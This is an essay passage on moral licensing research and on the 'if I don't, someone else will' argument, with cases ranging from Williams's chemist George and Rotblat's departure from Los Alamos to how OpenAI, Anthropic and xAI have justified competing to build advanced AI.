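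Company size can produce the same appearance. Suppose a company with 100,000 employees runs 20 community programmes and faces four lawsuits in a typical year, while a company with 5,000 employees runs one programme and faces a lawsuit every five years. The rates per employee are identical, but a simple comparison would show that the company with more good works also faces more lawsuits. Researchers can adjust for sales or assets, but neither measures how famous a brand is, and fame attracts both activists and charity partners.

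Another difficulty is that researchers usually get the scores from rating agencies, which rely heavily on what companies disclose and what journalists report. If a firm publishes its first detailed social report, the raters learn about programmes it has had for years and may also learn about its accidents. Its scores for good works and for harm can then both rise in the same year, even though the company's behaviour has not changed.

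In *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, Perkins, Liu and colleagues tried to test whether a firm's social record affects how its managers think and, through them, how the firm later behaves. They compared each firm's social performance with a target based on its own past and on similar firms. Firms that beat their target went on to do less good or more harm, while firms that missed it did more good or less harm. In the 7,412 observations reported in the *Supplementary Document to “Managerial Moral Self-Regulation”*, each point above a target based on the firm's own history was associated with a fall of 0.06 in its score for good works and a rise of 0.25 in its score for harm over the following year. Both effects were weaker at firms with many short-term investors, who give chief executives less discretion, as one would expect if the effects work through leaders.

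However, luck could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a firm's conduct never changes, and its score in year *t* is *m* + *e*ₜ, where *m* is its true level and *e*ₜ is random error. If its target is *m*, the firm is *e*ₜ points above target. The next year's error averages zero, so the expected change in the score is −*e*ₜ. A firm that was ten points above its target by luck will fall ten points on average, without any change in its conduct. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real scores mix luck with lasting differences between firms, so the expected fall is usually smaller than the gap above target, but it doesn't disappear.

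A check in the supplement shows how serious this could be. Perkins and colleagues repeated the analysis with RepRisk, an index of firms' exposure to damaging news about their social and environmental conduct. For each point by which a firm looked safer than its target, its risk rose by 1.06 points the next year. They took this as strong support for licensing. But luck alone would produce a very similar one-for-one reversal, and the same index supplied both the starting position and the change. Luck explains less of the main result on harm, to the extent that the errors in the two scores are unrelated.

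The experiments in the same project avoid this problem. Perkins and colleagues found that a better record improved managers' view of the firm and then of themselves, which shifted their decisions towards doing less good or more harm. They repeated some of the experiments with revised tasks. The experiments are probably the best evidence for the leadership route, though other licensing experiments looked equally convincing until independent teams repeated them with larger samples.

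Other research on managers supports consistency. In *Bolstering Managers' Resistance to Temptation*, Beaudoin, Cianci and colleagues (2018) reported that a firm's commitment to CSR made managers better at resisting temptation. A manager who thinks "we are a responsible company" may conclude that she has some leeway, or that people here don't do that sort of thing. We can't yet tell from the firm-level data which conclusion is more common.

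### Employees and borrowed standing

Vicarious licensing is the idea that one person's good deed can license another person's bad one. In *Vicarious Moral Licensing*, Kouchaki (2011) tested this in five studies and found that people were more willing to express prejudiced attitudes after members of their group had acted without prejudice. In one study, participants who identified strongly with those group members expressed more prejudice towards a Hispanic applicant. In another, participants first saw a member of their group make an unprejudiced hiring decision, and Kouchaki varied how closely they identified with the group. They were then more likely to reject a Black man for a job stereotypically associated with the majority.

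If this holds at work, a person could feel licensed just because her colleagues are conscientious, especially if the company is central to her identity. But Kouchaki's studies resemble Monin and Miller's hiring experiments, and Xiao and colleagues found almost no effect for ethnicity when they repeated one of those experiments. It would be surprising if someone else's good deed licensed people reliably when their own did not.

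The best-known workplace test is List and Momeni's *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017). They hired more than 3,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe images of text. They paid part of the wage upfront, so workers could easily cheat by keeping the money and leaving, or by reporting readable images as unreadable. Some workers also read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education programmes, and 20% more of them cheated. In the paper's 2021 version, with more than 1,500 workers, the figure was 24%.

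These percentages are relative to the rate of cheating among workers who read nothing about charity. About 16% of that group took the job and then dropped out. If dropping out were the only form of cheating, a 24% increase would bring the rate to about 20%, and the donation would have changed the behavior of roughly one worker in 25.

The wording of the message also mattered. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* reports that the increase was 30% when the message described the donation as made "on behalf of the workers". Burbano and Chiles (2018) pointed out in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* that the working paper's main results were statistically significant only with that phrase. Companies seldom announce their donations this way. The phrase makes the employer's gift something like the worker's own good deed, so the experiment is better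 evidence for ordinary licensing than for licensing by an employer's good deeds.

In a second experiment, List and Momeni cut wages and put the money into charity. Cheating rose by 25% when they redirected 5% of the wage, and by 53% when they redirected 29%. Licensing requires people to feel good about themselves, but these workers were also earning less and may have cheated out of resentment. A different experiment by Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier supports this suspicion. They asked 3,000 online workers to write advertising slogans and offered different rewards for writing more. Chicago Booth reported that 61% wrote a second set when no donation was involved and 52% when one was. In a Columbia Business School article, Meier attributed this to workers reacting badly when firms use good causes in a calculated way to raise profits.

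Burbano and Chiles got the opposite result. They hired 697 Mechanical Turk workers to make five market research calls each for an eyewear company. Some workers were told that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold. The others were told that it gave customers a second pair free. The researchers secretly owned all the phone numbers, so they knew who had called. Over 60% of workers lied at least once. After adjusting for workers' characteristics, those with the charitable employer falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, a slightly larger reduction than the 0.54 from having workers sign an honour pledge. The company's giving made no difference to how many workers invented survey answers to claim a bonus.

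They also surveyed about 200 full-time employees to find out why. People told that the employer was charitable were no more likely to feel that they were doing good by working for it, so its charity did not give them the moral credit that licensing requires. They felt worse about lying to it, at least if they believed its intentions were good. The phone experiment gave one hint of licensing, since workers who said they volunteered for charities lied more. But that credit would have come from their own good deeds, and the researchers had not assigned anyone to volunteer, so the volunteering may not have caused the lying.

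In a larger, later study, *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2022) hired 3,907 workers to enter information on websites that the researchers secretly controlled. Among workers told nothing about the employer's values, 22.0% skipped at least one entry, compared with 18.8% of those told that it gave 5% of its profits to community and environmental causes. The shares who falsely claimed a bonus were 10.7% and 8.7%. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but both effects became clearer after adjusting for workers' characteristics. The benefit mostly disappeared when the company also warned that it would check some of the work, perhaps because workers felt less trusted.

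People who are pressured into good behaviour may behave worse afterwards. Yam and colleagues surveyed managers and staff in China and the United States about helping at work, such as covering for an absent colleague. Chicago Booth reported that helpful employees felt more entitled afterwards only if they had helped because of outside pressure, and that this entitlement led to petty misconduct. If so, people who help because they want to would be less likely to treat their help as a license to misbehave. The surveys can't rule out that resentment causes both the reluctant help and the misconduct.

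Together, the workplace experiments give little support to the idea that employees cheat because their employer does good. The clearest sign of licensing appeared when the employer explicitly credited workers for its good works. Otherwise, those works mostly made workers slightly more honest or had no effect.

### Leniency from outsiders

If licensing depends on an audience, as Rotella and colleagues concluded, leniency from outsiders looks like a promising route, because companies have large audiences.

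Prosecutors are useful to study because, unlike customers, they have no personal interest in a firm's products. Customers may favour a responsible company because they think its products are better, or because they like the idea that some of their money goes to charity. Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, therefore looked at cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. More responsible firms paid about $2 million less in fines, although their bribes were no different and they cooperated no more with investigators. Hong and Liskovich attributed the discount to a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect influences judgements about them in another.

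Responsible firms may also hire better lawyers, which one couldn't tell from the bribe or the firm's cooperation. Even if the halo explains the whole discount, the firm receives the discount only after it has paid bribes and been caught. The discount could license misconduct only if managers knew about it, or at least sensed it, when deciding how much risk to take.

If they do know, they need not feel virtuous. A cynical manager could treat CSR as insurance, buying more of it when she expects trouble and taking more risks because she has it. From outside, that would look just like licensing. But fines that ignored the company's reputation would change her behaviour, while making her less proud of the company would not.

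The leniency also depends on people believing the firm is sincere. Meier gives the example of hotels that cite the environment when they stop changing towels daily, which puts off guests who suspect the hotel is just saving on laundry. A firm that builds its reputation on responsibility could lose more than an ordinary firm if people decide it was insincere, and managers who expect that would have a reason to be more careful.

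### When the product is the claimed good

A safety-branded lab claims to do good mainly through its models and the research that goes into them, which are supposed to make the arrival of advanced AI safer. A firm that funds a school and pollutes a river has done two separate things, and its managers might feel that the school makes up for the pollution. If releasing a carefully tested model is both the good deed and the risky one, the lab has no separate good deed to offset the risk. The idea of moral credentials fits this case better, since a worthy mission could make a doubtful release look innocent. But that is hard to distinguish from moral justification, because the purpose of the release is itself the excuse.

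Grieder, Kistler and Schmitz (2023), in *The Hidden Benefits of CSR*, compared an employer's charitable giving with work that does good in itself. They modelled their experiment on List and Momeni's and hired 2,365 online workers to look up the phone numbers of small businesses. After the work, they told some workers that the employer gave part of its wage bill to the World Wildlife Fund. They told others that the phone numbers would help a project to reduce firms' energy use. A further group heard both messages. Everyone then received an extra dollar and could give any part of it to the World Wildlife Fund.

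| What workers learned | Average gift | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about good works | 21.0 cents | 38.5% |
| The employer gives to charity | 26.2 cents | 46.4% |
| The work itself does good | 24.6 cents | 39.7% |
| Both | 27.0 cents | 45.1% |

The employer's charity made workers more generous. A second experiment with 1,156 workers produced a similar increase of 27%. Workers gave just as much to a charity the employer didn't support, so they were probably following the employer's example rather than its choice of cause. When the good came from the work itself, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. The margin of error, estimated from the spread of the donations, runs from about 1 cent below the control group to 8 cents above it. A large licensing effect on giving is therefore unlikely, but Grieder and colleagues didn't give workers a chance to cheat or to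 put other people at risk.

The workplace studies mostly measured misconduct at the employer's expense. People who distrust safety-branded labs worry instead about risks that employees take for the employer while the public bears the consequences. Management researchers call harmful conduct on an employer's behalf unethical pro-organizational behaviour. *Cleansing or licensing?* (2024) examined how employees behave after such conduct and the part CSR plays, but not whether CSR makes the conduct more likely. The reassuring results from Burbano and Chiles might even be misleading here, because admiring an employer gives a worker a reason not to cheat it but could also make her readier to cut corners when it needs to ship a product.

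Random assignment also leaves out who chooses to work at such a company. Hedblom, Hickman and List, in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry firm and studied more than 1,100 job seekers. Telling people that the work would benefit underprivileged children raised interest in the job by 26%, nearly as much as the 33% from offering $15 an hour instead of $11. The people this message attracted also worked faster and for longer. A company with a mission may therefore start with more conscientious staff, which would make it safer. But people who join for the mission probably identify with the company more closely than most employees, and Kouchaki found that people borrowed a licence from their group when they identified strongly with it.

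## "If I don't, someone else will" as a moral argument

The replacement excuse is the defence that refusing to act changes nothing because someone else would act instead. The good-actor rationale resembles it but claims more, because it says that a refusal would make things worse. People who argue about AI companies often slide from one to the other, and then to a conclusion about what is right. It helps to keep three claims apart:

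1. My refusal changes nothing, because someone else will do the same thing.
2. My refusal makes things worse, because a worse person will take my place.
3. Therefore I may do it, or even must.

Whether a replacement exists and how much harm he would do are questions of fact. Suppose a woman would do *M* units of harm in a job, her replacement would do *R*, and the chance that anyone replaces her is *p*. If she refuses, the average harm is *pR*, so taking the job leads to less harm on average only if *p* is greater than *M*/*R*. If the replacement would do exactly as much harm as she would, taking the job is never less harmful than refusing, and the two are equal only if replacement is certain. If she would do 60 units of harm and he would do 100, she needs to be more than 60% sure that he would replace her. If refusing would also let her do 20 units of good in another job, she needs to be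 more than 80% sure.

If someone's replacement would be worse than she is, her argument is less sensitive to doubts about whether anyone would step in. But she has to be right about how the two of them compare. The plain excuse that someone else would do it anyway doesn't require her to think so well of herself.

Neither fact shows that she may take the job. A torturer might truthfully say that his replacement would be crueller, but most people would still want a further argument before agreeing that he may continue.

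### George the chemist

The best-known case of this kind is in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). Bernard Williams, who wrote the half against utilitarianism, imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the work will go on without him, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist made the offer partly because that zeal alarms him.

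Williams granted both factual claims but disputed the moral step. Under utilitarianism, which judges acts by the well-being that results, George should accept. Williams traced this conclusion to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, according to which, if George knows that refusing will lead to a worse outcome, he is as responsible for it as if he had brought it about himself, even though another man's choices come in between. Anyone who accepts this doctrine can conclude "I must" directly from "my refusal makes things worse".

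Williams thought utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of his deepest commitments, and the utilitarian asks him to set it aside because another man's plans have changed which choice leads to the best outcome. Williams called such a demand an attack on a person's integrity, by which he meant something like wholeness, the fit between what a person does and what he believes in.

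He contrasted George with Jim, a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thought the utilitarian answer was probably right for Jim but "would be wrong" for George. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) warns against treating the two stories as simple counterexamples. Williams did care more about which considerations count than about the verdicts, but he still gave a verdict on George.

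Utilitarians often reply that George is being squeamish at the expense of the weapons' future victims. Williams thought this reply assumed what it had to prove. If George's discomfort is only an unpleasant feeling, it matters very little compared with the harm a weapon does. But George experiences it as a judgement that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken. Williams seems right about this, though his argument does little for the people whom the more zealous chemist's work will harm.

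Moral constraints are rules against certain kinds of act, even when breaking them would produce a better total outcome. Their defenders can defend George's refusal by saying that helping to make chemical weapons wrongs the victims, whatever his own commitments are. Williams didn't rely on this argument, and he thought it sensible to believe that any such rule would give way if the consequences were awful enough. But a constraint can explain why the zealous contemporary may be doing wrong by taking the job. Integrity can't explain this, because he has no commitment against chemical weapons for the job to violate.

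George's position differs from a safety-branded lab's in important ways. He would reduce the harm by working with less zeal than the other candidate. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to work about as hard as its rivals, so any benefit must come from something else, such as its safety research or its influence. George would also fill an existing vacancy, whereas a new company may add to the number of competitors. And it isn't obvious that integrity requires the founders of such a lab to stay out. If their deepest commitment is to making AI safe, building it carefully might express that commitment. Williams's argument gives more support to an engineer who thinks that nobody should build advanced AI, but whose friends tell her to join a lab because someone worse would otherwise take the job.

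Williams also admitted that examples like George's arbitrarily limit the alternatives. George can only accept or refuse the job, but a real chemist could also organise against the laboratory. Similarly, somebody worried about AI could work on safety at a university or for a government.

### Glover on the difference one person makes

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, argued from the consequentialist view that only outcomes matter, and still found the excuse weaker than it looks. He also started with a scientist working on chemical weapons, who agrees that it would be better if nobody did such research but points out that someone else would do it if he didn't. If this excuses the scientist, it is hard to think of a wicked job that it wouldn't excuse, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer.

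Glover separated "I make no difference" from "I make hardly any difference". To test the second claim, he imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's plate. On the second, the bandits feel guilty, but they notice that every plate holds a hundred beans and that nobody would miss a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They all go home believing they have harmed no one, but the villagers have again lost their entire lunch. Glover concluded that a person who contributes an imperceptible part of a harm is responsible for that fraction of it. He called this the principle of divisibility.

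If ten companies each bring a dangerous technology forward by an amount too small to notice, the divisibility principle implies that none of them can claim to have done nothing. But the principle doesn't rule out the replacement excuse. If another bandit would have taken his place, a bandit can still say that the villagers would have lost the same number of beans without him.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argued that a fair version of the question has to include everything about the act that affects its consequences. The scientist should then ask what would happen if every scientist took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. Nothing would change, which is what the scientist already claimed about his own choice.

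Glover's main reply was that the outcome is rarely the same when someone else takes the job. A scientist who chooses his work for its social value can do something more useful than weapons research. The other applicant, who doesn't choose his work for that reason, might well do nothing useful if he doesn't get the job. A scientist who accepts also makes weapons research slightly more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and one who refuses on principle makes it slightly less so. An applicant who is simply turned down has neither effect. The scientist could take the job and still campaign against such work, but he would look like a hypocrite. If he takes it intending to work slowly, he will have to pretend for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

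These effects belong in the sum at the start of this section, and they mostly count against taking the job. They are larger for well-known people. A respected safety researcher who joins a frontier lab brings it credibility that an unknown engineer doesn't, so the lab couldn't fully replace her even if it could easily fill the post.

Glover called side effects that reinforce themselves spirals. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, and then fewer people buy it. Refusals might build up in a similar way, since acts of moral independence, as Glover put it, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He admitted that nobody can usually say where a spiral will start or how fast it will run, and that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no prospect of other work might weigh all the side effects and find that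 they favour taking the weapons job.

Williams thinks George might be right to refuse even if his refusal makes things worse. Glover would accept the scientist's excuse if it were entirely true, but he thinks it seldom is.

Glover also answered Williams by criticising what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist, which holds that evil may come into the world, but not through me. He objected that when following the principle leads to a worse outcome, other people suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in evil. He denied that someone who overrides a moral feeling must lose his integrity. For example, a person may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, consider what they contribute to medicine, and decide that the first reaction was excessive. Glover also suspected that people confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. We admire a man who can't bring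 himself to shoot a captive, and conclude too quickly that he was right not to. The same confusion can lead people to approve of what an AI lab does because its founder is sincere.

Glover's view might have terrible results if everyone adopted it, because most people don't weigh consequences subtly and tend to favour themselves. This objection matters more for companies than it did for his scientist. Part of Glover's answer was that a person can consistently hold a morality that tells him to practise it in secret, but a company that publishes its reasons for competing isn't keeping them secret. Its rivals can all read the argument and use it to justify racing too.

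### Whether the excuse changes what people do

Economists have tested how people behave when they have this excuse. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered German students money to let a mouse be killed. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them. The experimenters paid to keep the spared ones alive. When students decided alone, about 46% accepted 10 euros. In another condition, a seller in charge of a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. About 72% of sellers were willing to trade for 10 euros or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was about 76%.

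This experiment is rather weak evidence for the replacement excuse, though people often cite it as support. A seller in the larger market could think that the buyer would go to someone else, but in the two-person market there was nobody else, so a seller who refused certainly saved the mouse. Yet nearly all of the increase had already appeared in the two-person market, and the further four points in the larger one are too few to distinguish from chance. Falk and Szech also suggested other causes, such as sharing the guilt with a trading partner and seeing that others were willing to trade. When Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the study, they attributed the drop in moral behaviour to making the decision repeatedly rather than to the market.

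Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) isolated the excuse better in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. A person is pivotal if the result depends on her choice. In the baseline, each participant chose alone between money and the life of one mouse. In the main condition, groups of eight decided simultaneously about eight mice, and all eight mice died if even one person chose the money. Significantly more people chose the money in the groups. The pattern reappeared in a second experiment with donations to charity instead of mice, and it grew stronger when participants repeated the task. People's beliefs about whether their choice would matter explained much of the difference.

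Those beliefs were reasonable. If each of the other seven people has a 46% chance of taking the money, the rate for individual decisions in 2013, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%. Taking the money therefore kills about a tenth of a mouse on average (8 × 0.013), compared with one mouse for a person who decides alone. A strict consequentialist should be more willing to take the money in the group than alone. The experiment shows that people respond to the excuse, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

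Even if people in a group refused as often as people deciding alone, the chance that all eight would refuse is 0.54⁸, or about 0.7%, so the mice would almost always die. Some dangers from AI may have this structure, because a single reckless developer could be enough to cause a disaster. Each careful person in such a group can correctly say that their own refusal achieves very little, but they would all do better with a rule that also binds those who would not refuse.

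Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, compared people who could take a selfish action with people who could take the same action but knew that someone else would have the opportunity if they declined. Knowing this made people more inclined to act selfishly when no social norm classed the action as immoral, but made no difference when such a norm existed.

Chemical weapons research like that in George's laboratory carries a strong stigma, so a chemist who says that someone else would do it will persuade few people. No comparable norm forbids training a more capable AI model, and many people admire it, so this is the sort of setting in which Bartling and Özdemir found that the excuse works. Their result also gives Glover's side effects more weight. If public refusals help to create a norm, and a norm weakens the excuse for everyone, a refusal could help prevent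 such work later even if it stops nothing today. The experiments involved small sums and strangers, though, and people who decide about a technology worth billions may be harder to shame.

### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

Many of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb relied on a version of the good-actor rationale. They reasoned that Nazi Germany might build one, so the Allies had to have one too. Unusually, the premise about Germany turned out to be false while the work was still going on.

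Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in 1944 so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he soon saw that this reason didn't really justify his presence, but he kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that his whole purpose in being there had gone, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

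Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. Japan did not replace Germany in the argument as the rival that might build one first. An article in CERN Courier notes that people knew Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, and that few at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue.

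Rotblat had talked to colleagues about why they stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and they would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Still others agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He considered all of these scientists part of a minority with a social conscience, and said that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

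Staying wasn't necessarily wrong. A person can join for one reason and later find a better one, and shortening the war with Japan was a serious reason. But anyone who relies on the good-actor rationale should worry about how little happened when its main premise failed. By then the scientists had a half-finished experiment, colleagues they respected and careers to protect, and none of that depended on Germany. Even Rotblat stayed for months because he couldn't rule out a remote possibility, and it is easy to keep believing that a rival might find a shortcut. AI developers have several rivals, so if one of them became careful or fell behind, another could take its place in the argument.

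The authorities also suppressed most of the side effects that Glover later described. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file that accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that the file was largely invented, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. His colleagues therefore did not learn that he had left on principle, so his example could not start a spiral of departures.

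Rotblat's departure didn't stop the bomb, so the excuse that someone else would do the work would have been accurate in his case. He moved to medical physics and spent decades working against nuclear weapons, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work. It may have done more good than anything he could have done by staying, but he couldn't have known this in 1944. Forty years after he left, he wasn't sure he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

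*Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, October 2026) draws the parallel with AI. Vendrov, who used to work at Anthropic, wrote that nobody can understand the company without imagining themselves among the Los Alamos physicists after the first test. He pictured its founders asking each other whether they were really going to do this, and answering "There is nobody else who can." The scene is invented, so it is evidence of how one former employee sees the company, not of what the founders said. The test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so the threat that had brought many of the physicists to Los Alamos was already gone.

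The argument is harder to defend for AI than for the atomic bomb. An Allied bomb could deter the use of a German one because the Allies controlled whether theirs went off. Having an AI system first deters nobody if the danger is that its developer loses control of it.

### Whether reducing the risk of extinction can excuse adding to it

George's choice would affect how quickly a weapon arrived, but some people at frontier labs believe that they are building something with a substantial chance of killing everyone. In an online forum, a critic of Anthropic and a defender of plans broadly like Anthropic's argued over whether building such a thing could ever be permissible. The defender claimed only that some plans of this type could be good, not that Anthropic's actual plan was. An example with invented numbers illustrates where they disagreed.

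| Chance of extinction | The lab stays out | The lab competes |
|---|---|---|
| From a rival's system | 25% | 12% |
| From the lab's own system | 0% | 8% |
| Total | 25% | 20% |

The defender argues that the total risk falls by five percentage points, which is an enormous good. The critic replies that the lab used to pose no danger and now runs an 8% risk of killing everyone, and that reducing the risk from others doesn't entitle it to do that.

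The critic argued that if several people are planning to kill Bob, you still may not try to kill him yourself, even by a method that is less likely to work. The defender thought the comparison misleading, because if you decide not to commit a murder, the victim normally lives, whereas if a lab decides not to build AI, someone else's AI may still kill everyone. The defender instead compared the lab to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a fatal illness. The critic answered that surgeons need the patient's consent, and that operating without it is wrong even when the odds favour operating.

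The defender then pointed to nuclear weapons. Keeping them risks a catastrophe, yet many people who want mutual disarmament don't think a country should give them up while its enemies keep theirs. The defender also conceded that a company would be highly reckless if it were the only one able to cause extinction and could remove the danger by stopping. On this view, a company may continue only because other developers exist.

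The critic distrusted this. A general who is certain war is coming will never accept responsibility for starting one, and people who are certain AI is coming can excuse themselves in the same way. Yet governments could still ban the largest training runs. The critic also argued for firm rules on the practical ground that people are bad at predicting the indirect effects of breaking them. If a company worth billions shut down because it feared causing extinction, the public and the staff of other labs might take the danger far more seriously. This would be Glover's side effect on a very large scale, but the defender doubted that rivals would change course.

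A rule against risking extinction needs a threshold, because almost any powerful technology carries some tiny chance of disaster and banning every such technology would be absurd. Supporters of the rule have to justify where they set that threshold. The critic could fairly reply that 8% is above any sensible threshold.

The defender's argument depends on estimates that nobody can check. If competing reduces the rivals' share of the risk only to 20% instead of 12%, the total becomes 28% and the lab has made things worse. An eight-point error is easy to make when estimating the risk of an event that has never happened, especially for people who already want to build the system. The defender accepted that a developer must allow for its own bias and overconfidence before relying on such a calculation.

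The lab does not have the consent that might justify its choice. Jim had something close to consent, since the captives could see the soldiers, understood the offer and begged him to take it. If the table is right, everyone alive is safer with the lab than without it and would have reason to agree, but nobody has asked them, and many might doubt the numbers.

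## How AI companies have stated the case since 2015

On 25 May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say he doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the people who built it would earn start-up pay if it worked. He also said the project would support all regulation. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

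Altman's email already contains the first premise of the good-actor rationale, that someone will build advanced AI regardless. He wrote less about the second, that the new developer would be safer. He objected to Google mostly because of who would own the result. That June he sent Musk a fuller plan to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest kind of future. He also called safety a first-class requirement. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

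Google was the obvious rival because in 2014 it had bought DeepMind, the London lab with the most ambitious research programme of the time. Musk has often said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, dismissed his fears about AI and called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. This is Musk's account of a private argument, but his emails from the time fit it. In February 2016 he wrote to his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the lab won.

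OpenAI's public announcement in December 2015 was gentler than what its founders had written privately about being first. It didn't mention Google, and it described a leader among others, saying that when human-level AI came within reach it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The two aims are compatible, but the aim of being first better explains why the founders soon concluded that they needed enormous sums of money. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk told its leaders that they had no chance of staying relevant beside Google without billions of dollars a year.

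The court record also shows the founders using the argument on each other. In September 2017, when OpenAI was less than two years old and its founders were negotiating over a for-profit arm, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an AI dictatorship. They shared his fear that DeepMind's chief executive might create one, and therefore objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email, they asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive and whether AI was really his main motive.

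### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence could become a competitive race without time for precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building such a system before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

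This clause sets out when the good-actor rationale would stop applying. If a lab competes because the alternative is a careless developer, it loses its reason to compete once a careful developer is ahead. Few later statements by any lab are as specific. But OpenAI kept a lot of discretion, because it would judge whether a rival shared its values and was careful enough, and how likely the rival was to succeed. A company that had just spent billions on computing would find it easy to decide that a rival fell short on at least one of these criteria.

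The clause also depends on a lab being able to recognise the last stage when it arrives. Two labs could each have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and each could think that the other should assist. Even if both had adopted the clause, they would still need a way to decide which was ahead.

OpenAI still pointed to the clause in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but by then it had added another argument. Many people at the company thought it would be safest for advanced AI to arrive soon and then develop slowly, partly because a late start would leave a large stock of unused computing power that could make progress sudden. In his 2015 argument, Altman assumed that other people would bring about AI. If an early arrival is instead an advantage, as the newer argument holds, a lab has less reason to regret speeding up AI development.

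The best-known time OpenAI might have merged with a safety-minded rival had little to do with the clause. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, then a director, testified in Musk's case that in the following days the board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He said he was very unhappy about it, and the merger did not happen. Altman returned within the week. His 2026 principles leave out the promise made in the clause.

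### Founders who distrusted the previous lab

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Several had worked on GPT-3, the language model that led much of the field to believe that larger models would keep getting better. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that OpenAI's leadership had generally accepted this "scaling hypothesis" when many others had not. The two groups therefore agreed about how powerful the technology would become. The founders also concluded that such a significant technology had to be built well, because the models are unpredictable and hard to control.

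Amodei has been fairly restrained about why he and his colleagues left OpenAI. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to take some people you trust and pursue your own. This implies that he trusted OpenAI's leaders less, but it falls well short of calling them reckless.

Musk was blunter when he founded xAI in 2023. That March he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In April he told Tucker Carlson that he would offer a third option besides Google and OpenAI, which he considered too close to Microsoft. When he introduced xAI in July, he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. Altman had made almost exactly the same argument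 in 2015, but by 2023 OpenAI was one of the developers Musk wanted to beat.

Musk thought xAI would be safer because it would build a "maximum truth-seeking" AI. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, because they are an interesting part of it. This argument is weak because people often kill things they find interesting in order to study them, as they have done with frogs.

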